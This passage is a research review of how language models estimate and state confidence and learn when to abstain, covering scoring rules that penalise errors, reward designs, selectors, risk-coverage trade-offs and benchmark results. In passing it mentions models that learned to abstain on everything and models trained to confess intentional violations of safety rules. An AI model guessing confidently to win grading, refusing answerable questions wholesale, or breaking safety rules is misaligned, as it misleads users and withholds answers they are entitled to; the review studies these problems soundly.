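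These results make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning simply destroys a model's ability to estimate its own accuracy. But Li and colleagues tested how well confidence ranks problems and solutions, though they call this calibration. Their score isn't a probability, so it can't be too high or too low in the way a stated confidence of 70% can. They also began with a model that had already been post-trained, so their comparison doesn't show what was lost from the base model. And the models were given maths problems and had to attempt every one, so the results provide no evidence about arbitrary facts or abstention.

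Developers can also train confidence separately from ability. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) proposes CaOPD, a form of on-policy distillation in which the model learns to state its confidence along with its answer. The method replaces the target for the stated confidence with a value based on repeated sampling and leaves the rest of the distillation unchanged. The model becomes better calibrated without losing ability. According to the paper, the more usual approach, reinforcement learning with a reward adjusted for confidence, suppresses overconfidence but is often unstable and can make models so cautious that their reasoning gets worse.

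## Whether scoring and training can teach a model when to abstain

Developers often use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, and most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason models still hallucinate after post-training. They propose a scoring rule under which a model scores highest by abstaining when unsure. Researchers have since tried stating such rules in prompts and building them into training.

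### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response. If a model has no information about a person's birthday, its expected score is 1/365 of a point for naming a date and zero for answering IDK. Kalai and colleagues (2025, Observation 1) prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. At least one answer has some chance of being right, so its expected score is above zero, while IDK always scores zero. Letting the model search the web doesn't change this, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search fails.

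Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way and give no credit for IDK. The nine include GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs software. The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates responses to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10, but its grading instructions suggest that IDK may score below a fair response containing a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues expect new hallucination benchmarks to help little as long as the main ones reward guessing, so they want to change how the existing benchmarks are scored.

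### A penalty that sets the threshold

Their remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the deduction in the question. The model reads that it should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, IDK earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If its chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

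This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table gives the expected score for three thresholds and three levels of p.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Score if p = 60% | Score if p = 80% | Score if p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 | +0.5 |

(The first version of the paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would make it worth answering at any confidence above two thirds.) At t = 0 the penalty is zero and the rule becomes ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

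School and university entrance exams have long used penalties like these, and so have some earlier tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues go further and propose adding the penalties to the benchmarks that developers already care about and always telling the model the threshold. If the threshold is hidden, no model is best overall, because a cautious model scores higher than a bold one when the penalty is high but lower when the penalty is low. A model that is told the threshold can adapt to it, so a single model can be best at every threshold.

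They call this ability behavioral calibration. At every stated threshold, a behaviorally calibrated model answers when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and otherwise abstains. It never has to state a probability, and an auditor can test it by comparing its right and wrong answers across thresholds. If the model that has learned the birthdays of 80% of the people it is asked about is behaviorally calibrated, it names a date for everyone at t = 0 and is wrong about 20% of the time. At any threshold above 1/365, it abstains on the people it doesn't know and makes no errors.

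### Whether models follow a scoring rule in the prompt

In the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues simplify the rule so that a right answer earns 1 point, IDK earns t and a wrong answer earns nothing. Answering still has the higher expected score only when p is greater than t. They tested four frontier models under this rule. Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that all four abstained more as t rose, but when t was 0.75 or 0.9, each scored less than it would have by always abstaining.

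Moon asked whether a model that abstains more under such a rule is really applying the threshold. The main experiment used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of post-training. The models answered short factual questions with and without an extra line in the prompt: 'Reply with only your answer, or with "I abstain".' The table shows the average share of questions on which they abstained.

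| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line raised abstention by about 70 percentage points at each threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it slightly reduced it in both formats. A model with fixed beliefs that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at every higher one. Without the extra line, the models' decisions broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions, on average.

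The models may have understood the rule but not known how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether it would give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two models with 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, scored 0.31 and 0.46. But when these two had to decide about real questions, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

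Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found much the same in larger models. They gave 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions in school maths, medicine and science, and told them the penalty for an error, which ranged from 1 to 100 points. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and were wrong on more than 10%. With a penalty of 100, a model that is wrong on 10% of questions loses about nine points per question on average, while one that always abstains scores zero.

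A more elaborate prompt does reduce errors. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence, announced payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, and added five principles about truthfulness, humility and evidence. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, GPT-5 mini normally answered 97% of questions and got 53% of those wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. The average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was also smaller, at 10 points compared with 17 under a simpler request for confidence. Abstention improved similarly with other models and on two other sets of factual questions.

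Even so, GPT-5 mini did not follow the payoffs. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, which exceeds the 0.4 for abstaining only if p is above 70%. Its answers were right 64% of the time and so earned about 0.29 points each. The two other models in the main comparison also earned less per answer than they would have for abstaining, so all three would have scored higher by never answering.

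Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini. Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 barely changed the error rate among its answers, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut that rate to 28.5%. With a reward of 40, the best policy is to always abstain, since even a right answer earns only 1 point, yet the model still gave about two thirds of the answers it had right. It seems to have treated the large reward as general encouragement to abstain, without using the number to calculate whether to answer.

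### Training with a penalty for errors

Developers can also put the penalty into the reward used for reinforcement learning. Mohamadi and colleagues do this in a method they call reinforced hesitation, which gives a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for IDK and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected reward than IDK when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), so the rule is the same as Kalai and colleagues' with λ = t/(1 − t). The main difference is that Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty.

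They first trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones.

With a penalty of 20, the model learned to abstain on everything. This probably happens because a model early in training is seldom right 95% of the time, so it loses points on average by answering. Once it always abstains, every response earns zero, and training has no higher-scoring response to reinforce. The model with a penalty of 10 nearly did the same. It abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles about 80 steps into training, but on only 10% by step 300.

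The method also worked on harder problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. As the penalty rose from 0 to 10, the share of problems that Qwen3.5-4B got wrong fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstention rose from almost nothing to 34%. Models trained on one set of medical exam questions showed the same pattern on another set they had not seen. These models don't state a confidence, so the results measure their decisions to answer or abstain, not their confidence calibration.

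Training one model for all penalties was much less successful. When Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty during training and stated it in the prompt, the model's abstention rate on MATH changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models. It also did slightly worse than a model trained with the average penalty throughout. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* when they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems with a random threshold in each prompt. The model learned to abstain at about the same rate whatever the threshold, even at t = 0, where it should never abstain.

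Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, offer a partial explanation. They multiply all the points in Kalai and colleagues' rule by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one −t and IDK 0. Their form of reinforcement learning samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the average of the others. If all eight responses in a group give an answer, raising t from 0.65 to 0.85 lowers every score by 0.2. The differences between the scores stay the same, so the change doesn't affect what the model learns from that group. The threshold matters only in groups where some responses abstain and others don't, and a model that rarely abstains produces few of these.

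Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions from TriviaQA using four variants of this method, with three runs of each, and tested them at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which they had not used in training. The original model, with the threshold in its prompt, answered 34% of the questions wrongly. The best variant answered 6% wrongly, largely because it answered far fewer questions. But when the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions it answered fell by only about 2 percentage points, and it fell just as much for a variant whose reward ignored the stated threshold. No variant was clearly better than the others, because the differences between them were inconsistent from run to run. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, all four scored below a model that always abstains.

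Training with a fixed penalty can therefore make a model more cautious and greatly reduce its errors. It has been much harder to train a model to become more or less cautious on request, as behavioral calibration requires.

### Training a model to state its confidence

To avoid this problem, the model can output its confidence as a number, and a simple program can compare that number with the user's chosen threshold. The model then doesn't have to interpret the threshold, but the confidence it reports has to be accurate.

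Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, designed a reward for this. The model gives an answer and a confidence c. It earns 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between c and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one −c². If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

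p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)².

The last term is zero when c equals p and reduces the reward otherwise, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. If an answer is 60% likely to be right, stating 60% confidence gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives only 0.20. When the model reports its true chance, its average reward is p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

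Some other confidence scores lack this last property. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, a model that reports its confidence honestly would average about −0.19 points for an answer with a 50% chance of being right, and exactly 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong and reported with 0% confidence. The model would therefore score higher by deliberately answering wrongly. Damani and colleagues prove that suitable bounded scores avoid this problem.

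Wu and colleagues derived the same reward from the rule of Kalai and colleagues. Under the *Nature* scoring, a model with confidence c answers at every threshold t below c and abstains, earning t points, at every threshold above c. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, it earns c + (1 − c²)/2 if its answer is right and (1 − c²)/2 if it is wrong. Doubling these and subtracting 1 gives 2c − c² and −c², the rewards that Damani and colleagues use. Training a model to report its confidence honestly therefore trains it for every threshold at once. It also avoids the difficulty that Terven and colleagues describe, because every response contains a confidence that the reward can score.

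Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward and compared it with the same model rewarded only for correct answers. They trained one pair of models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the other pair on maths problems. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from the HotpotQA questions so that the models would often lack information. In the table, the calibration error is the ECE of the stated confidence, and the last two columns are averages over datasets that the models were not trained on.

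| Training data | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | With Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths | Right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths | With Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The new reward greatly improved confidence calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, and it also cut calibration error by about half on unfamiliar data. Prompting had less effect than the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinary HotpotQA model to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. But the models trained with the new reward still answer every question, so they make about as many errors as before. Errors fall only when someone uses the stated confidence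 to withhold answers, and with a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, a 75% confidence threshold could let through many answers that are much less than 75% likely to be correct.

A model can also lower its calibration error without learning anything useful, for example by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The HotpotQA model did better, with the AUROC of its stated confidence rising from 0.50, which is chance level, to 0.69. When Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to state its estimated chance of being right, the model gave 29% for nearly every answer in two of three runs. A single run on Qwen2.5-7B was more successful.

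Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very difficult competition problems. Their training produced a lower calibration error than ordinary reinforcement learning (0.18 against 0.56) and a higher AUROC (0.90 against 0.79), with no loss of accuracy. If the model abstained whenever its confidence was below 50%, it would give a wrong answer or withhold a right one on 22% of problems instead of 61%.

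They then tested the maths-trained model on the factual questions of SimpleQA, of which it answered only 6% correctly. Training had reduced its calibration error on these questions from 0.82 to 0.46 and raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects, and they note that the result is close to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. But an error of 0.46 is still very large, since the model could have been almost perfectly calibrated by stating 6% confidence every time. If it abstained whenever its confidence was below 50%, it would still give wrong answers to at least 40% of the questions, compared with at least 80% before training.

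### Learning which answers to withhold

A developer can leave the answering model unchanged and add a separate component that decides which of its answers to release. Terven and colleagues compared their reinforcement learning with two such components. The first uses P(True), the probability that the original model gives to "True" when it is shown a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. This probability is often too high, so they corrected it using 500 questions with known answers. The second, a learned selector, is a copy of the model that they fine-tuned on 8,000 of the model's own answers, each marked right or wrong, and then corrected in the same way.

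The scores in the table are averages per question at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, and always abstaining scores zero.

| Method | Coverage, TriviaQA | Wrong among answers | Score | Coverage, NQ-Open | Wrong among answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Corrected P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
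| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector released more answers than corrected P(True) and fewer of them were wrong. Its three training runs took under two hours, compared with almost 24 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs. Its probabilities were also more accurate, with the Brier score falling from 0.189 to 0.154.

On NQ-Open, the selector's probabilities were again more accurate than corrected P(True), and its AUROC was 0.14 higher, so it was clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But only 57% of the answers it released were right, when the thresholds required at least 65%. This is probably because Terven and colleagues corrected its probabilities on TriviaQA, where the model is right far more often. The automatic grading also caused some of the shortfall by rejecting correct answers in unexpected wording.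 A partial human review raised the selector's score to −0.004, still no better than always abstaining.

Moon saw the same dependence on the data with P(True) alone. When Moon corrected it on TriviaQA and used it on the more obscure questions of PopQA, with a threshold of 0.75, the models scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. When corrected on PopQA and used on TriviaQA, P(True) was too cautious, but at a threshold of 0.5 it still beat the prompt with the extra line about abstaining. A developer who sets a threshold on easy questions should therefore expect too many errors on hard ones.

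All these methods need questions with known answers. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, tried to do without the known answers. They had a model answer each training question and recorded the average log-probability it gave to the words of its own answer. They then fine-tuned the model to say "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest averages and to repeat its own answer to the rest.

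Asaria and colleagues tested this on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using trivia questions about people and things that did not appear in the training questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers that were wrong fell from 44.5% to 16.4%, while coverage fell to 38%. Using known answers to fine-tune the model to abstain wherever it had been wrong gave 14.9% at about the same coverage. Across all six models, they found no reliable difference between this and their own method, which needs no answer key, although with 700 test questions they could have missed a modest difference. They did not test the models on a different kind of question or measure confidence calibration, since the models state no confidence.

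The method can't catch errors that the model makes confidently. Asaria and colleagues report that the signal missed wrong answers to 36% of all questions. That figure must come from a setting with much higher coverage than the comparison above, where no model answered more than about 7% of all questions wrongly. These missed errors help explain why coverage has to fall so far before most of the errors disappear.

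### Judging its own knowledge or refusing by habit

A model that abstains more and errs less may have learned to refuse whenever a prompt mentions abstention, or to refuse questions that are hard for most models, rather than to judge what it knows. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, refusing every question about an obscure person would avoid most errors, but the model would also withhold the answers it has learned.

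Blanket refusal is easy to detect. Zong and colleagues ask the model for its best guess after each abstention and check whether the guess is right. When they told Llama-3-8B only to output IDK if it was uncertain, it answered just 0.2% of PopQA questions, so it was refusing regardless of what it knew. With their full prompt, it abstained on 69% of the questions it would have got wrong and 20% of those it would have got right.

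This rules out indiscriminate refusal, but a model that can tell which questions are generally hard would also pass. Likewise, the models Mohamadi and colleagues tested on logic puzzles abstained far more on the harder ones, but a model might recognise a hard puzzle from features such as the number of people in it, without knowing its own abilities.

In a more direct test, Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its own corrected P(True) exceeded a stated threshold of 0.5 or 0.9. In a control, the model learned from another model's estimates instead. If the training taught OLMo 3 something about its own knowledge, its own estimates should have led to better choices than the other model's, but they did not. Moon concludes that OLMo 3 had learned which questions are difficult in general. Qwen2.5-7B did do better with its own estimates, but only slightly and in a single run, so the result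 may depend on the model.

OLMo 3's abstention after training was also fragile. At a threshold of 0.75 it answered 1% of questions, but when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, it answered more than 93%. The requested length shouldn't affect a judgement about what one knows. The model also answered more questions at a threshold of 0.5 (31%) than at 0.3 (17%), although a higher threshold should lead to fewer answers. Training on four thresholds instead of two largely fixed the order, and the model then answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But the request for a short reply still undid the abstention.

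The best evidence that training can teach a model when to abstain comes from methods that use the model's own signals. Wu and colleagues found a higher AUROC on SimpleQA, which suggests that their model learned something more general about its own answers, since a habit of refusing certain maths problems would not obviously help there. Asaria and colleagues used only each model's own probabilities to choose when to abstain. They found that training a model harder on its uncertain questions, without letting it abstain, did not reduce errors, so extra practice on those questions can't explain the gain.

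However, they did not repeat Moon's test of training a model on another model's probabilities. Subject popularity alone could explain part of their result, because errors are concentrated on rare subjects. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate was 89% for the least popular quarter of subjects and 32% for the most popular, so a model that only learned to recognise unfamiliar-looking names would also avoid many errors.

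## How many correct answers abstention gives up

In the birthday example, a model can distinguish exactly between the dates it has learned and those it hasn't, so abstaining on the rest gives up only the one guess in 365 that would be right by luck. Real models also learn some facts unreliably. A model that saw a date once in training may sometimes recall it correctly and sometimes get it wrong. If it abstains to avoid the wrong dates, it also withholds correct ones. How many it loses depends on how much higher its confidence is when it is right than when it is wrong.

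### Calibrated but unable to choose

Confidence calibration doesn't determine how many correct answers abstention gives up. A model that reports 75% confidence on every question and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no reason to withhold one answer rather than another. It lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence. Its AUROC, a measure of discrimination, is 0.5 when ties count as half. A model that is always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones has an AUROC of 1.

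Suppose another model names dates for ten people and gets eight right. It reports 100% confidence in four dates, and all four are correct. It reports 75% confidence in four more, three of them correct, and 50% in the last two, one of them correct. This model is also perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.81. A user can have the model output IDK when its confidence is below a set threshold, but this reduces its coverage.

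| Lowest confidence allowed | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| 75% | 80% | 7 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 100% | 40% | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The risk–coverage curve plots the risk, shown in the last column, against coverage for every threshold. If the model had reported 80% for all ten dates, it could only withhold answers at random, and on average 20% of the remaining answers would be wrong at any coverage. With perfect discrimination, it would withhold just the two wrong dates.

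In the table, the model gives up one right answer to avoid the first error and three to avoid the second. A calibrated model that withholds answers of confidence p loses p/(1 − p) right answers for each error it avoids. That is 1/364 for a guess about a stranger's birthday, 1 at 50% confidence and 9 at 90%. Abstention therefore gives up very few right answers per error avoided on facts the model has never seen, which are the ones behind the lower bounds, and many on facts it almost knows. The formula matches the penalty t/(1 − t) that Kalai and colleagues propose for errors, so choosing a threshold t amounts to deciding how many right answers one would give up to avoid a wrong one.

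### The 52% simulation

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that current models are too poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones to remove most of their errors without also giving up too many correct answers. They illustrate this with a simulation in which a model answers 75% of 25,000 questions correctly. Each right answer gets a random confidence score from Beta(1.8, 1), which leans towards high values, and each wrong answer gets one from Beta(1, 1.3), which leans towards low values. Yona and colleagues chose these distributions to reproduce the confidence that Nakkiran and colleagues had measured in a well-calibrated model.

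They then corrected the scores with isotonic regression, which adjusts them to match the observed accuracy without reversing their order. This made the model almost perfectly calibrated, so the remaining difficulty comes from the overlap between the scores for right and wrong answers. The AUROC was 0.71. To cut wrong answers from 25% to 5% of all questions, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers.

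A direct calculation from the two distributions gives nearly the same figure, 54%, and also gives the rest of the curve:

| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Right answers withheld | Coverage | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 100% | 25% |
| 20% | 4% | 92% | 22% |
| 12.5% | 20% | 72% | 17% |
| 5% | 54% | 40% | 13% |
| 1% | 85% | 12% | 8% |

The model can remove its first errors by withholding few correct answers, but it has to withhold far more to remove the last ones. The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. At that target, about one in eight of the answers it still gives is wrong. To bring errors down to 5% of the answers given, it would have to withhold about 97% of its correct answers.

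The result depends on the assumed overlap, so it matters whether real models discriminate better. Yona and colleagues find that published AUROCs on realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. One method averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, and GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68–0.72 on biographies. They estimate that the same reduction in errors would mean withholding about 28% of right answers at an AUROC of 0.85, and that the loss falls below 5% only at 0.95 or above. Many of these measurements come from older models. But the small model that Wu and colleagues trained to state its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on competition maths but only 0.70 on SimpleQA, so good discrimination in one subject may not carry over to factual recall.

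Three experiments from the previous section, in which a prompt or training made a model abstain more, offer a more direct check on the simulation. The comparison doesn't require matching starting error rates, because the share of right answers lost for a given proportional cut in errors depends only on how the scores overlap.

| Experiment | Errors removed | Right answers lost | Loss in the simulation for the same cut |
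|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues, GPT-5 mini on PopQA | 61% | 21% | 30% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B on MATH | 76% | 29% | 48% |
| Asaria and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B on trivia | 86% | 43% | 64% |

All three models lost fewer right answers than the simulation predicts, so the 52% figure is probably too pessimistic as a general estimate. The comparison is rough, since prompts and training can also change which answers a model gets right. Even so, the losses are much larger than the near-zero loss in the birthday example.

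### Missing self-knowledge or failure to use it

A model might answer wrongly because nothing inside it distinguishes the error from a correct answer, which would limit any method of abstention. It might instead have an internal warning signal that doesn't affect its output, a problem that better training or a monitoring tool could fix.

Yona and colleagues conjecture that the information is often missing. They point out that probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true, generalise poorly to new kinds of question. Models also make some errors with high internal confidence. When researchers trained models to confess their misbehaviour, the models learned to admit intentional violations of safety rules but not hallucinations. Other researchers believe that models encode the truth and that better probes will find it. Yona and colleagues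 doubt that this holds for the huge number of rarely mentioned facts.

However, there is good evidence of unused information for questions that have no available answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half of their questions had an answer. The others asked about things like unsolved problems and future events, or came with a text that lacked the necessary information.

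Before a model writes its first token, it computes a score for every token it could choose. Nguyen and colleagues calculated a margin by taking the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtracting the highest score among 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown". A positive margin means that the top answer token scored higher than the top abstention token. The sign of the margin correctly indicated whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time.

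The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of them. So the models often answered a question despite some indication that it was unanswerable.

A transformer's final state is the sum of contributions from its attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and its feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable dial to each candidate component and tuned the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They also applied pressure to open every dial in one run and to close every dial in another. The components that mattered were those whose dials did not move with this pressure. They made up between 2% and 12% of each model, with a median of about 5%.

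Components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining. Even when a model correctly abstained, the running total favoured answering through about the first 80% of its layers, then dropped sharply. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that abstention works as a late correction that is often too weak to overturn the tendency to answer.

They tried two ways of improving the decision. The first multiplied the output of the abstention-promoting components by up to three. The second left the model unchanged and trained a small separate network to decide whether to abstain, using the contributions of the important components. The table gives averages over the ten models. The last figure for false answers follows from the network's average accuracy and its rate of needless abstention.

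| Method | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Abstention components amplified threefold | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Separate network decides | about 24.5% | 12.7% |

Amplification prevented false answers but caused almost as many needless abstentions, as one would expect from simply raising the threshold. Even multiplying by 1,000 did not eliminate false answers. The separate network reduced both kinds of mistake, so it made better use of the available information. Most of its benefit came from answering more questions, and false answers fell by only about five percentage points.

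The network given the important components was right 81% of the time. A network given the same number of randomly chosen components was right about 69% of the time, no better than the original model. The first network also improved accuracy on two new sets of questions, by about seven points on average.

These results show that models can fail to use information they have about whether a question is answerable. They don't refute the conjecture of Yona and colleagues, because Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. A model can often identify an unsolved problem from its wording, or detect that a passage lacks a necessary detail. But a question about a birthday looks the same whether the model has learned the right date or a garbled one. For such partly learned facts, the missing-information explanation remains plausible.

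### Giving the answer with a warning

When a model can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, Yona and colleagues propose that it answer anyway and express how unsure it is, a goal they call faithful uncertainty. In the ten-birthday example, the model would give all ten dates but introduce the two at 50% with words such as "possibly". The user then receives all eight correct dates, instead of the four that remain when the model avoids every error.

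The aim is for the wording to match the model's internal confidence, which Yona and colleagues measure by asking the same question repeatedly. An answer's internal confidence is 1 minus the share of responses that contradict it. Its decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give it from the wording alone, as estimated by another language model. A response is faithful to the extent that these two numbers agree:

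faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|,

where the average runs over the claims in the response. A developer can therefore train and test for faithfulness without knowing which answers are true. Current models have much room to improve. On a version of this measure that gives equal weight to every confidence level, they typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and 0.5 means that the wording has no relation to confidence.

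The proposal preserves information, but it does not make any answer more accurate. Yona and colleagues redefine a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong date introduced by "possibly" no longer counts as one. The lower bounds classify each response as either valid or wrong, with no separate category for a hedged error. A user who acts only on confident answers still faces the same risk–coverage curve. But users can now choose a different threshold for each question, or check a doubtful date, neither of which would be possible if the model had only said "I don't know".

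Faithful wording also does not prevent consistent errors. The model that names 1 January for every unseen person never contradicts itself, so stating that date without hedging would be perfectly faithful. Yona and colleagues call such cases honest mistakes and say that only more knowledge can fix them. Reward-based training may create more of them, because it can make a model repeat its most likely answer every time.

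Training a model to hedge is also difficult because its knowledge changes during training, so an example that teaches it to express doubt about a fact may be out of date by the time the model learns from it. The model might also learn to hedge whenever it sees an unfamiliar name, the same shortcut that Moon found in models trained to abstain.

### Figures for deployed models

OpenAI published SimpleQA results for o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini in September 2025. The newer model abstained on about half of the questions, made 65% fewer errors than o4-mini and gave only 8% fewer right answers. In the simulation, the same cut in errors would lose 35% of the right answers. The newer model may be much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, or it may know more, in which case its extra right answers would offset some of those lost by abstaining.

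Later models show a clearer tension between avoiding errors and giving right answers. Yona and colleagues plotted published results for leading models on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the test, and no model combined many right answers with few wrong ones. Most answered nearly every question and made many errors, while those with fewer errors abstained often and gave fewer right answers.

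The most recent comparable figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed to test both factual recall and abstention. It covers business, health, law, software and other fields, and the current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so abstaining scores zero and answering raises the expected score when confidence is above 50%.

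The benchmark's unusual "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct, including abstentions. A model's rate can therefore get worse as it learns more. If a model is right on 50% of questions, wrong on 10% and abstains on 40%, its rate is 20%. If it then correctly answers half of the questions it had abstained on, its rate rises to 33%, although it makes no more errors.

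Any two of the three published figures (accuracy, net score and hallucination rate) are enough to work out the shares of right, wrong and other responses. The table gives these shares for three models. The figures for Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), and those for GPT-5.5 come from an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its results are not directly comparable with the older ones.

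| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong among right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | AA-Omniscience, older version | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

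(The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.) Gemini 4 Carbon's share of right answers was about 9 percentage points lower than Claude Fable 5.1's, and its share of wrong answers was about 17 points lower. Its net score of 54 was the highest of any model. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A model can therefore now answer most of these questions correctly and make few errors, though Gemini 4 Carbon left more than a third of them without a full answer.

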